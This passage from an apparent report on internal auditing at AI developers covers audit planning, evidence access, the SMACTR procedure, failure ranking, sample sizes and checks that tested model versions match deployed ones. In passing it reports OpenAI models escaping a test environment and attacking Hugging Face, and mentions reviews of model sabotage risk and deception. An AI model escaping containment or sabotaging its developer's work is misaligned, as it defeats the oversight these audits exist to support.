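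Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement in which an employee heads the audit team, plans the work, reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The head of audit can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and still hire, for example, a biologist for six weeks when nobody on the team can judge a test for weapons knowledge. The company can also change the mix of employees and outsiders as its models become more capable. People may be unsure who is responsible for a finding and who must check that the problem is fixed, so the contract has to settle this in advance.

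Outside participation can look more independent than it is. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. METR could still usefully point out where the evidence was thin, but a false answer from the company would have been hard to detect. A head of audit who uses outside reviewers in this way should tell the board what evidence the reviewers did not see.

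### How often to look

A company has to decide how often to revise its audit plan and how often to audit each area. Revising the plan takes little work, mostly by the head of audit. The IIA's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. The case for quarterly reviews is strong in AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By then, a plan that the board approved in July would have been based on an outdated view of the threat.

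The audits themselves take much more time, both for the auditors and for the engineers who answer their questions. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits governance and the more stable systems. They would reserve quarterly audits for the areas that change fastest or have just had a serious failure, because constant audit preparation leaves a safety team less time for its other work.

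Events can also trigger an audit. If a company releases a model without a required sign-off, auditors can carry out a "rapid assurance review" in six to eight weeks rather than wait for next year's review. Its conclusion will be narrower, and it will disrupt a team that may already be dealing with an emergency.

Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. In the dosage case, a program could have compared the model version in the medical test log with the version about to go to customers, and raised an alarm if they differed or the log had no version. Such a check would run at every release and would hardly disturb anyone. But it would not have revealed that the questions were all in English. Gomez and colleagues add that these tools are expensive to build and collect sensitive data, and that someone has to audit the tools as well.

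### What the auditors may see

The IIA expects internal auditors to have unrestricted access to everything they need. At a frontier developer, that access creates a security risk because an auditor's account is another way to steal a model. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four classes, taken from earlier work on external reviews of safety frameworks, and weigh each class's usefulness to the audit against the harm a leak would cause.

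| Class | Examples | Sensitivity | What it would show in the dosage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organisation charts, board minutes | Low | The company required "safe medical advice" but did not specify languages |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation, records of data filtering | Moderate | All 2,000 test questions were in English, and a filter had removed most Tagalog health leaflets |
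| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident reports | Medium to high | Nobody repeated the test after the training mix changed, because nobody thought it mattered |
| Technical | Model weights, test results, system logs, history of the training code | Highest | The change to the training mix came after the test, and the new model gave dangerous doses |

Companies have little reason to withhold structural information, which is often partly public already, and auditors cannot plan their work without it. But it describes only what the company intends. Procedural information lets auditors judge whether a control is well designed, which is sometimes enough for a useful conclusion. For example, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether people could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes, and made recommendations from documents alone.

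Auditors have to interview staff and read their incident reports to learn whether they follow the procedures. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, but auditors who looked at actual practice found that staff were not following them. Interviews can be uncomfortable for a company because they reveal the shortcuts teams take under pressure, and a manager may be tempted to call this information too sensitive to share with auditors.

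Companies can most easily justify refusing to share technical information, but this refusal also harms an audit the most. Without that information, auditors can say almost nothing about a model and much less about the systems around it. Gomez and colleagues recommend partial access instead of refusal. Auditors who review governance would read documents on ordinary company computers, and only technical specialists would handle model weights, in a "clean room" much like the secure rooms proposed for outside auditors. A company can also limit the time and the number of queries. OpenAI set such limits in 2025 when it let Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, read the normally hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

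When auditors cannot get the evidence they need, professional standards allow them to give a weaker conclusion. "Reasonable assurance" means that they had enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. "Limited assurance" means that they did less work or saw less evidence, and they have to explain how this affects their conclusion. This gives the head of audit some leverage, because if a manager denies the auditors access to test results, they will report that to the board.

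### One year's plan

Suppose the developer in the dosage case sets up an internal audit team with a head of audit and three auditors. Each auditor has about 40 working weeks a year after holidays and training, so the three have about 120 auditor-weeks between them. The head of audit sets aside 16 of those weeks for one unplanned review, 12 for checking that teams have fixed earlier problems, and 10 for updating the plan and reporting to the board, which leaves 82.

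The head of audit lists nine areas that need attention. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 working days (20 weeks) for a model-level audit and 80 (16 weeks) for a system-level audit. They give no figure for a governance audit, so the 10 weeks here are a guess that reflects its lower cost.

| Area | Level | Auditor-weeks | In this year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tests in every supported language | Model | 20 | Yes |
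| Tests for cyberattack abilities | Model | 20 | Yes |
| Protection of the weights | System | 16 | Yes |
| Records of changes to data and training | System | 16 | Yes |
| Release decisions | Governance | 10 | Yes |
| Tests for biological weapons abilities | Model | 20 | No |
| Filters that block harmful answers | Model | 20 | No |
| Response to incidents | System | 16 | No |
| Internal use of unreleased models | System | 16 | No |

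The five areas in the plan use all 82 weeks, and the four left out would need another 72. Hiring outside specialists to audit the biological tests would reduce the shortfall to 52 weeks.

Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. Customers and independent researchers attack a public model's filters every day, so the company will hear about many failures without an audit. But nobody outside the company can check how employees use unreleased models. There is a good case for auditing internal use this year and the protection of the weights next year, particularly if a security firm has recently tested that protection.

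The plan also covers each area only once. If the company releases three major models in the year and the auditors repeat the medical and cyberattack audits for each, those two areas will take all 120 of the team's weeks. It would be better for the auditors to examine once whether the testing method is sound, and for software to confirm at each release that the testers applied it to the right version. The software check is much weaker than a full audit, but repeating the full audits would leave no time to examine other risks, such as who could steal the model.

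The head of audit should show the board the whole table, including the rows marked "No". Directors who approve the plan then know that nobody independent will look at incident response for at least a year. If an incident goes badly, the company will have a record of who accepted that risk and why.

### What the European code requires

Many frontier developers have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Commitment 8 covers responsibility for "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, from identifying risks to monitoring them. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

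This addresses part of the accountability gap, because a company that has signed cannot easily say afterwards that the job belonged to no one. The commitment lets the company choose how to staff and structure the work. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit function as one way to meet the commitment. Whether a company's arrangement is any good depends on choices described above that a document assigning responsibility does not settle, such as whether the person responsible can see technical evidence.

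### What developers had in place in 2026

Public evidence about developers' internal oversight is patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For governance and accountability, its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C minus, Meta a D plus and Alibaba Cloud a D minus. The panel failed Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

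These grades are only a rough guide to whether a company audits itself, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing and the other concerns the company's structure and mandate. The panel's recommendations are more useful. It urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit, and found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without top executives' agreement. It told Meta to establish ways to audit its safety framework. It wanted to end the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on the risks of new models.

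The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. An internal auditor who checks a company against its safety framework can only apply the version in force. If the leadership deletes a promise, the company can pass the audit more easily without breaking any rule. The auditor can still, and probably should, report the change to the board.

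OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that could receive an auditor's report. The committee approves the safety and release of new models, according to Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined it in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

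A committee with expert members and power over releases is more than many boards have, but it fills the board's place in the Three Lines Model and does not replace the third line. Its members still need someone other than management to tell them whether the test results they see are reliable. Outsiders may provide some of that assurance. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company, and linked this to commitments it had made to the White House. One of them, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much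 more restrictive.

Employees also see the committee as a place to take complaints. After OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the autumn, they wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety warnings and cited an internal investigation. Whoever is right, staff who doubt that they can safely raise a concern with management need someone else to go to. Schuett suggests that internal auditors fill this role.

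OpenAI's second line changed in the summer, although accounts differ on how much. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said the leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget corrected its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team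 that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The two sides agree that separate people are responsible for separate dangers. TNW makes a reasonable case for this, since specialists who work next to the engineers may be more useful than a central team whose warnings everyone ignores. The disadvantage is that nobody below the head of safety may have an overview of all the dangers. If the specialists report to Jain, as OpenAI says, they can still challenge the teams that build the models. But if the heads of those teams decide the specialists' pay and promotion, the second line has lost most of its independence from the first.

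The reorganisation also gives some reason to doubt that findings about governance last. An auditor who had mapped OpenAI's safety responsibilities in June would have had to check them again in August. That month, according to TNW, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached a level OpenAI classes as critical, and it did not say who made the decision. An internal auditor could find out by asking who held each duty in the company's safety framework before July and who holds it now, and checking that the person named knows about it.

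## Carrying out an audit during development

Auditors need a procedure, even when they have a board to report to and access to the developer's staff. Raji and colleagues call theirs SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They expect the work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike the way AI teams usually work.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients and has adopted principles of transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles, and another wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Each stage of the audit produces documents.

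| Stage | Product team and engineers write | Auditors write | Both write | What the stage settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; a statement of the principles that apply | Social impact assessment; ethical review | | Which harms to look for |
| Mapping | | List of people involved; interview notes | Failure analysis | Which failures to test first |
| Artifact collection | Model cards; datasheets | Checklist of documents | | Whether testing can begin |
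| Testing | | Test results; risk chart | | How likely and how serious each failure is |
| Reflection | | Summary report | Plan for fixing problems; design history file | What to fix, and what to advise about the launch |

### Scoping

The auditors first read the product team's plans and ask the team to confirm which principles apply. They hardly touch the system itself at this point. They look for similar products from the same company or its competitors, and try to work out whom the new product could hurt.

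An audit depends heavily on a precise description of the system's intended use, a practice that Raji and colleagues take from medical devices. A flat piece of wood is a medical device if its maker sells it for holding down a patient's tongue, but otherwise it may be a lolly stick. Similarly, an image-sorting program that is almost harmless when used to find cats can be dangerous when used to find tumours.

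The auditors then write a social impact assessment, which describes how the product could change people's lives, for better or worse, and how far the setting would magnify any harm. An ethical review uses this assessment to judge whether the project fits the company's principles. For the photo booth, the worst likely outcome is a disappointed or excluded customer, while the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the separation of a family.

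Scoping can fail because the reviewers share the developers' blind spots. For example, engineers who always smile for photographs may not think of customers who don't. Raji and colleagues therefore want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review. For the screening tool, that might mean a social worker and a parent whom the authorities once investigated by mistake. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers, after their first verdict, whether they might later have reason to regret it.

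### Mapping

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out how the system works and who made it, still without testing it. They list everyone who contributed and what each person did, so that a later investigator knows whom to ask. They also read the records of any earlier versions and draw a diagram of the system, which is most useful when several models feed into one product.

Raji and colleagues borrow staff interviews from internal audit in finance. The auditor brings a list of topics to each interview but also follows up on the answers. For the screening tool, one topic should be the balance between false alarms and missed cases. Catching more abused children usually means investigating more innocent families, so whoever set the balance made a value judgement, even if it felt like a technical choice. The auditor should record who made that choice and why.

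The auditors and engineers also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they examine how each part of the system could fail and what would happen if it did. The method comes from a 1949 US military procedure, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). When Raji and colleagues proposed it for AI, they knew of nobody who had applied it to ethical risks in a large commercial system.

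For the screening tool, the analysis quickly identifies failures that could ruin lives. A false alarm wastes the time of overstretched staff and may break up a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. More surprisingly, the analysis shows that the seemingly harmless booth may exclude customers who are autistic, who come from cultures where people look serious in photographs, or who want a formal portrait.

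Auditing a system part by part can miss harms that arise even when every part works as designed. Suppose the screening tool gives a family a higher score because of an earlier investigation. That score prompts another investigation, which raises the next score. An engineer who checked the database, the model and the display separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), another method from safety engineering, is better suited to such loops. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), it focuses on interactions between components and on feedback between the system and its surroundings. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied both methods to text-to-image models and found STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that come from context, such as how a company organises its development work.

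Neither method has much of a track record in AI. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) treats them as complementary but reports finding no earlier study of what machine-learning practitioners thought of using FMEA for social and ethical risks. An auditor might sensibly use FMEA to examine individual components, then trace how each serious harm could occur even if all the people and software involved performed as intended.

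### Ranking the failures

Engineers commonly rank failures by a "risk priority number". They score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores.

Suppose the auditors of the screening tool compare two failures, with scores invented for this example. When a family moves to a new county, the tool sometimes fails to find the family's old records and rates an endangered child as low-risk. The auditors score this failure 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get 162. The tool also sends some routine calls to the wrong queue, which wastes a few minutes of staff time each time. This failure scores 4, 7 and 6, for a product of 168. A team that fixed failures in order of their total scores would fix the queue first.

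This happens because the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. Multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as two and a quarter times as bad as a severity of 4, a comparison nobody would make between a child's death and a few lost minutes. The result also depends on the numbers the team chose for the scale. If they had labelled the same grade of harm 10 instead of 9, the order of severity would stay the same, but the product would be 180 and the endangered child would come first.

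Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted SMACTR for medicine and kept the risk priority number only for deciding what needs attention first. They warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable. They also want auditors to name unacceptable outcomes in advance, as hospitals do with surgery on the wrong limb.

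Auditors can avoid most of the problem by sorting failures by severity first. They can then use frequency and difficulty of detection to order failures that are about equally severe. Defining the grades in words also helps. In Liu and colleagues' example, an audit of software that detects hip fractures, the top grade for frequency meant several times a day and the bottom grade meant at most once in six months.

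Where auditors have data, an estimate in real units is better than any score. If the missing-records failure hides an endangered child in one of every 2,000 reports, and the county receives 20,000 reports a year, the tool will misjudge about ten endangered children a year. These figures are also invented, but a director would find ten children a year much harder to ignore than a score of 162.

### Collecting the documents

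Next, the auditors gather the documents the developers should have produced during development and check them against a list. If an essential document is missing, the auditors should postpone testing.

Two of these documents have fairly standard forms. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended use, how its makers built and tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how people collected the data and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it.

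An error in Raji and colleagues' own example shows why auditors should check such documents. The photo booth's smile detector learns from CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. The invented datasheet gives the people in it as 14.2 per cent lighter-skinned and 85.8 per cent darker-skinned. Its source, a table in *Diversity in Faces* by Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), has these two figures the other way round. The age and sex figures match the table, so somebody almost certainly swapped the two skin-tone labels when copying them. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) also reports that light-skinned faces are over-represented in CelebAMask-HQ, a collection derived from CelebA.

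The slip doesn't affect Raji and colleagues' argument, but it could do harm in a real audit. An engineer who trusted the datasheet might add photographs of lighter-skinned people and make the imbalance worse. The checklist would not reveal the error, because the datasheet exists and has a number in every space. An auditor could find it by checking the source or looking through a few hundred of the photographs.

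Traceability, borrowed from aerospace, makes such checks easier. The booth's camera is required to respond to customers' smiles, and an auditor should be able to follow links from that requirement to the dataset, the model version, the test and the person who approved the result. If a link is missing, the auditor knows where to start asking questions.

Developers' documentation often has gaps. *AuditMAI* (2024) cites research in which AI documentation omitted relevant features of the systems. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write a missing document afterwards or make the team write it. However, an explanation written months later is weaker evidence than a note from the day of the decision, so the auditor should at least record who wrote the document and when.

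This stage and the one before it depend heavily on cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an audit of the social network X by outsiders who had only part of its code and no access to its engineers. They had no interview notes or settings to provide, so they listed the points where their investigation could go no further.

### Testing

The auditors now try to cause the failures they ranked highest. For the booth, they look for pictures that the smile detector gets wrong. For the screening tool, they can invent families and change one detail at a time, such as the neighbourhood or the parents' income, to see whether the tool treats race or poverty as a sign of abuse.

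Deliberate attempts to cause a failure can show that it exists but not how common it is. For that, the auditors need a large enough sample of ordinary cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector misses 20 of 400 smiles in one group of customers and 60 of 400 in another. The miss rates are 5 and 15 per cent, a gap of 10 percentage points. Another 800 smiles would give a slightly different answer, so the auditors should calculate a margin of error:

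1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.041

The true gap is therefore probably between about 6 and 14 points, which gives the auditors some confidence that the detector works less well for the group with 60 misses.

If the auditors had tested only 40 smiles from each group and found 2 misses in one and 6 in the other, the gap would still be 10 points, but the margin of error would be about 13. The true gap could then be as large as 23 points, or there could be no gap. Reporting "no significant difference" would be statistically correct, but the board might take it to mean that the detector treats both groups equally. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the auditors would need about 270 smiles from each group.

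It is better to decide how many cases an audit needs before testing starts. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) recommends planning an audit this way, as doctors plan a trial. The company can then also see early on how much expert time the audit will take, since in medicine a specialist has to check each answer.

The hip-fracture audit found serious failures in software whose average performance was excellent. Researchers in Adelaide had trained the software on more than 45,000 X-rays. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the software found 95.5 per cent of fractures, slightly more than the best radiologist in the study, and raised fewer false alarms than the doctors.

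Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who did the audit, then looked at individual errors. The software had missed an extremely obvious fracture, and many of its mistakes involved hips with unrelated bone disease. A further search for every hip with abnormal bones or joints showed an error rate of 50 per cent in that group, compared with 2.5 per cent overall.

Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such a result in a larger sample, because small groups have wide margins of error and an auditor who examines enough of them will find a bad one by chance. They also suggest choosing some groups in advance, with advice from people who know the work. In another of their examples, a model learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly by recognising the tube that doctors insert as treatment. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, the model scored 0.94 for patients with a tube and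 0.77 for patients without one, whom doctors most need to find. The screening tool could make a similar mistake if it learned to recognise families that social services were already helping.

The auditors finish this stage with a chart that rates each risk as high, medium or low by likelihood and severity. A rare but fatal failure could be rated medium, so the company should decide beforehand that any failure that could kill someone counts as high.

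### Reflection and the decision to launch

In the reflection stage the auditors compare the test results with the principles they started from. They update the failure analysis and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems they found.

Raji and colleagues would let the photo booth go ahead after some changes. The engineers could retrain the detector with more pictures of the people it fails. The company could treat a smile as a popular pose and drop any claim that it reveals happiness. The automatic camera could stay off until a customer agrees to it on the screen, with a notice about how the company stores pictures of faces. Customers whose smiles the detector misses would lose little, because they could still use the booth as an ordinary photo booth.

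No similar list of changes would make the screening tool safe. Better data might reduce both kinds of error, but the remaining errors would still leave children in danger or separate families. Changing the tool's alarm threshold mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Families also can't opt out as a booth customer can. Raji and colleagues say the company may have to halt or cancel the project while it considers whether the use is ethical and whether its team can make the necessary fixes.

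Their discussion leaves out what happens without the tool. Human screeners also miss abused children and suspect innocent parents. If a careful trial showed that screeners made both errors less often with the tool, cancelling it would harm people too. Liu and colleagues suggest using human error rates as a benchmark where they exist. But Company X has no such evidence, and until somebody collects it, holding the tool back is the better choice because the families would be the ones harmed by a mistake.

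The auditors put all the documents into an "algorithmic design history file" and summarise them in a report. Someone who opens the file years later should be able to reconstruct the main decisions. The idea comes from medical devices. On 2 February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration began to apply a new rule based on an international standard, as its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains. "Design history file" is no longer a defined term, but manufacturers must still keep complete and traceable evidence of how they designed a device, according to Scilife's *Design History File*. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* reported that inspectors may now also read a manufacturer's internal audit reports if they have a reason to.

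A good report may change nothing if nobody follows up on it. The plan for the booth should name the engineer who will retrain the detector and give a date. An auditor should later repeat the test that the old version failed.

### Audits in practice

Few SMACTR audits have been published, and researchers carried out the ones described here. A Dutch thesis, *Auditing Algorithms* (2020), applied the procedure to RobBERT, a language model for Dutch. The hip-fracture audit used Liu and colleagues' adapted version.

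Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), a team from Volkswagen and several German research institutes, designed their own audit procedure instead of using SMACTR and piloted it in two organisations. In *Pragmatic auditing*, they object that SMACTR suits only internal auditors and one phase of a system's life, and they doubt that it can reveal whether a system is "really ethical". They recommend that developers write out their argument for why the system is good enough, so that auditors can challenge the argument's assumptions. Company X could apply this to the screening tool by having its engineers explain why they expect the tool to do better than the people it advises.

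*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) gives a much fuller account of an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, although that audit did not follow SMACTR. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months, during which they joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published ethical principles for AI in November 2020, and in late 2021 its internal audit function hired an outside firm to find out how far staff had adopted them. The firm reviewed the company's rules and examined selected projects through interviews and sample documents, but did not inspect code or data, or test any model.

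The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, or 50 weeks for one person working full time. Roughly four full-time employees had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting the principles into effect. Mökander and Floridi argue that the expense can pay off, and cite an estimate that fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design.

Most of the difficulties they saw are common in large companies. People could not agree on what counted as AI. One manager said that "we are not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. Departments also understood risk differently. Researchers thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. The company had spent over six months writing the principles and another year spreading them, but some employees still hadn't heard of the document that explained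 how to apply them.

The auditors also had difficulty assessing software from suppliers. When they asked how one system's training data had been collected, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest", and explained that the supplier had not shared the data. A company that audits only what it builds may encourage its teams to buy their riskiest systems from someone else. Mökander and Floridi therefore want purchasing rules to include the same ethical requirements.

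Open-ended questions worked better than a yes-or-no checklist. The most useful discussions came when the company's experts and the auditors argued about how to measure properties such as a model's fairness. The approaching audit also prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles, although several interviewees worried that people were preparing more for the audit than for the problems it was meant to address.

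One employee could not see what questions about assumptions and documents had "to do with AI". Mökander and Floridi defend process checks on the grounds that they require less access to secrets and can improve future systems. They concede that an audit without technical tests cannot establish how a system will affect people over time.

The study is good evidence of what makes an audit hard to run. It provides almost no evidence that audits make AI safer, because Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure that. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. Mökander and Floridi disclose this and say the research was independent, but a critical verdict on the audit as a whole would have been awkward to publish.

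*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) draws on interviews with 34 people in seven countries. It finds that AI ethics audits follow the stages of a financial audit but tend to be weak at involving the people affected, measuring success and reporting outside the company.

### What the procedure leaves open

Raji and colleagues explain how to audit a system but leave each company to decide which systems to audit. AstraZeneca made that decision by listing examples instead of defining AI. Its rules excluded an ordinary statistical test during data analysis but covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial. The company then graded systems by the harm they could do and by how much they decided without a person. This was practical, but it did not produce a full list of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business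 to pick projects for them. A team with something to hide could have kept its project from the auditors. A company that wants a reliable audit should give its auditors a complete inventory and let them choose.

SMACTR also has no pass mark for a principle such as fairness, and Raji and colleagues call setting one a challenging problem. The auditors can't determine the pass mark from their data, so the company has to choose it, preferably before anyone sees the results.

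Suppose Company X decides that the smile detector may miss at most 5 percentage points more smiles in one group than in another. The detector fails the larger test above, since even the low end of the range is about 6 points. The smaller test was inconclusive, so the company also needs a rule for unclear results. It could reasonably launch a photo booth with an unclear result and keep measuring, but it should treat an unclear result for the screening tool as a failure.

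Liu and colleagues recommend a similar limit after launch, which they call a "hard stop threshold". The people responsible agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, and they withdraw the system immediately if it falls below that level. This way, they don't have to argue about whether to stop when stopping is most expensive.

The last open question is who can stop a launch. Raji and colleagues place a go-or-no-go decision after the audit and say company leaders can use the findings to inform it, but they do not give anyone in particular the power to refuse. If the head of the product makes the decision, the audit is only advice. A company should name the person who decides before scoping begins, and anyone who launches against the auditors' recommendation should have to sign a written explanation. In Company X's case, if the consultancy refuses to build the screening tool, the client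 can take the audit's worst finding as a reason to hire a less careful firm.

### Models without a single use

Scoping an audit starts from the system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has more than one. For example, staff in a county that cannot buy a screening tool could paste a caseworker's notes into a chat assistant and ask how urgent the case is. The developer might never learn of this, and the assistant's auditors would have had no reason to study child protection.

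MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends a separate audit for each application, arguing that language models are hard to audit more because their uses vary than because they are technically complex. This gives the job to people who understand the setting. The county, unlike the developer, knows what happens to a family after an urgent rating. But the county can't retrain the model, and if a thousand customers each audit their own use, they may all find the same fault and be unable to fix it.

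Both the developer and its customers therefore have to audit. *Auditing LLMs*, by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, proposes a three-layered approach that covers the company behind a model, the model itself and the applications built on it. Liu and colleagues divide the work similarly for medicine. A developer can retrain the model or change its instructions for use, while a hospital can add human checks, keep certain patients away from the software or stop using it.

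When the developer's own auditors scope the audit, they have to list many uses instead of describing one. They can take the most common uses from records of what customers ask, and add rare uses that could do great harm, including some that the developer forbids. The failure analysis should then start from the harms, since there is no single product to analyze. The model card should state which uses the developer tested, so that the county can see that child protection is not among them.

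Testing each combination of use and language takes much more work. If the auditors choose 20 uses in 10 languages and want 270 cases for each combination, they need 54,000 cases, many of which only an expert can judge. They will have to test the most dangerous combinations properly and test others little or not at all. In the dosage case, the list of combinations would have included medical questions in Tagalog, and somebody would have had to either test that combination or accept in writing that it was untested.

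The final decision also has to be more detailed than a yes or no. The developer might release the model for general writing, require customers to add human review for medical uses, and block the uses that failed. Such an approval covers only the uses the auditors considered. If the records later show that counties have begun to ask about children at risk, the auditors need to go back to scoping.

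## Testing whether controls worked, and what that proves about safety

A written control can fail because staff ignore it or because following it doesn't make the system safer. Internal auditors therefore examine a control's design (whether it would manage the risk if everyone followed it) and its operation (whether people followed it). Gomez and colleagues expect auditors at a frontier developer to test both. It is harder to establish how much a working control reduces the danger.

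A hypothetical developer tells its board, "We tested every model version for dangerous abilities before staff could use it." This claim concerns use inside the company, so the evidence has to come from the company's own records.

The rule behind this claim has a design flaw. It requires tests but sets no consequence for a bad result, so staff could use a version that failed every test and the claim would still be true. An auditor should report this before checking any logs, because even perfect compliance with the rule would prove very little. If the company responds by barring staff from using any version that scores above a set limit, the auditor can then check whether they followed the revised rule.

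### Records and exceptions

The auditor first needs a definition of a "version". A training run produces many saved copies of a model, and staff may use the same copy with different tools or without its safety filters, which can change what it can do. One workable definition is any combination of weights, tools and filters that someone outside the training team can send requests to. The auditor also needs a definition of "before". The strictest reading is that the tests ended before access opened, even if nobody used the model until a week later.

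| Record | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Register of model versions | The list to sample from, with a fingerprint of each version's weights |
| Test log | Which version the testers ran, which tests they finished, when, and with what result |
| Access log | When the first person outside the training team could use the version |
| Change log for code and settings | Whether anyone altered the version after the tests |
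| Waivers and committee minutes | Who allowed staff to use an untested version, and why |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file of weights, and it changes if anyone changes the file. Among other checks, Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the safety-tested version with the version in use.

The auditor should also decide what counts as an exception before looking at any results. Versions with no test and versions that staff could use before their tests ended are obvious exceptions, but the auditor should also count tests that crashed halfway or whose fingerprints don't match.

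A missing record also has to count as an exception, because otherwise a team could avoid an exception by losing the log. This will sometimes be unfair to a team that ran the test properly. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's normal deletion schedule had erased data that investigators needed, and the remedy was to keep the data longer.

If a director signed a permitted waiver for a test, staff broke no rule, but the claim made to the board that the company tested "every" version is still false. The auditor should count the waiver against that claim and report it separately from breaches.

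### Whether the list is complete

An auditor who samples from the register can pick only registered versions. Suppose the register lists 400 versions, all properly tested, and staff also used 40 unregistered versions that nobody tested. The true failure rate is 40 in 440, or about 9 per cent. A bigger sample would not help, because the auditor could check all 400 registered versions and find no exceptions.

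Unregistered versions are also unlikely to resemble registered ones, because a team too rushed to register a version has probably skipped the tests as well.

To look for versions missing from the register, the auditor can pick versions from records that other people keep, such as the files in storage, the jobs on the computing cluster and the requests to the company's internal model server, then look for each one in the register. The compliance check works in the opposite direction, starting from the register and looking for a test. However, if a researcher copied the weights to another machine and ran them there, the model server would have no record of the run, though the storage system might have logged the copy.

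### How many versions to check

Checking a version by hand means reading its test log and perhaps interviewing the tester, so the auditor will probably check only a sample. If 5 per cent of versions broke the rule, each random pick would have a 95 per cent chance of being compliant, and the chance of 59 compliant picks in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 0.05. An auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen versions and finds no exception can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent broke the rule.

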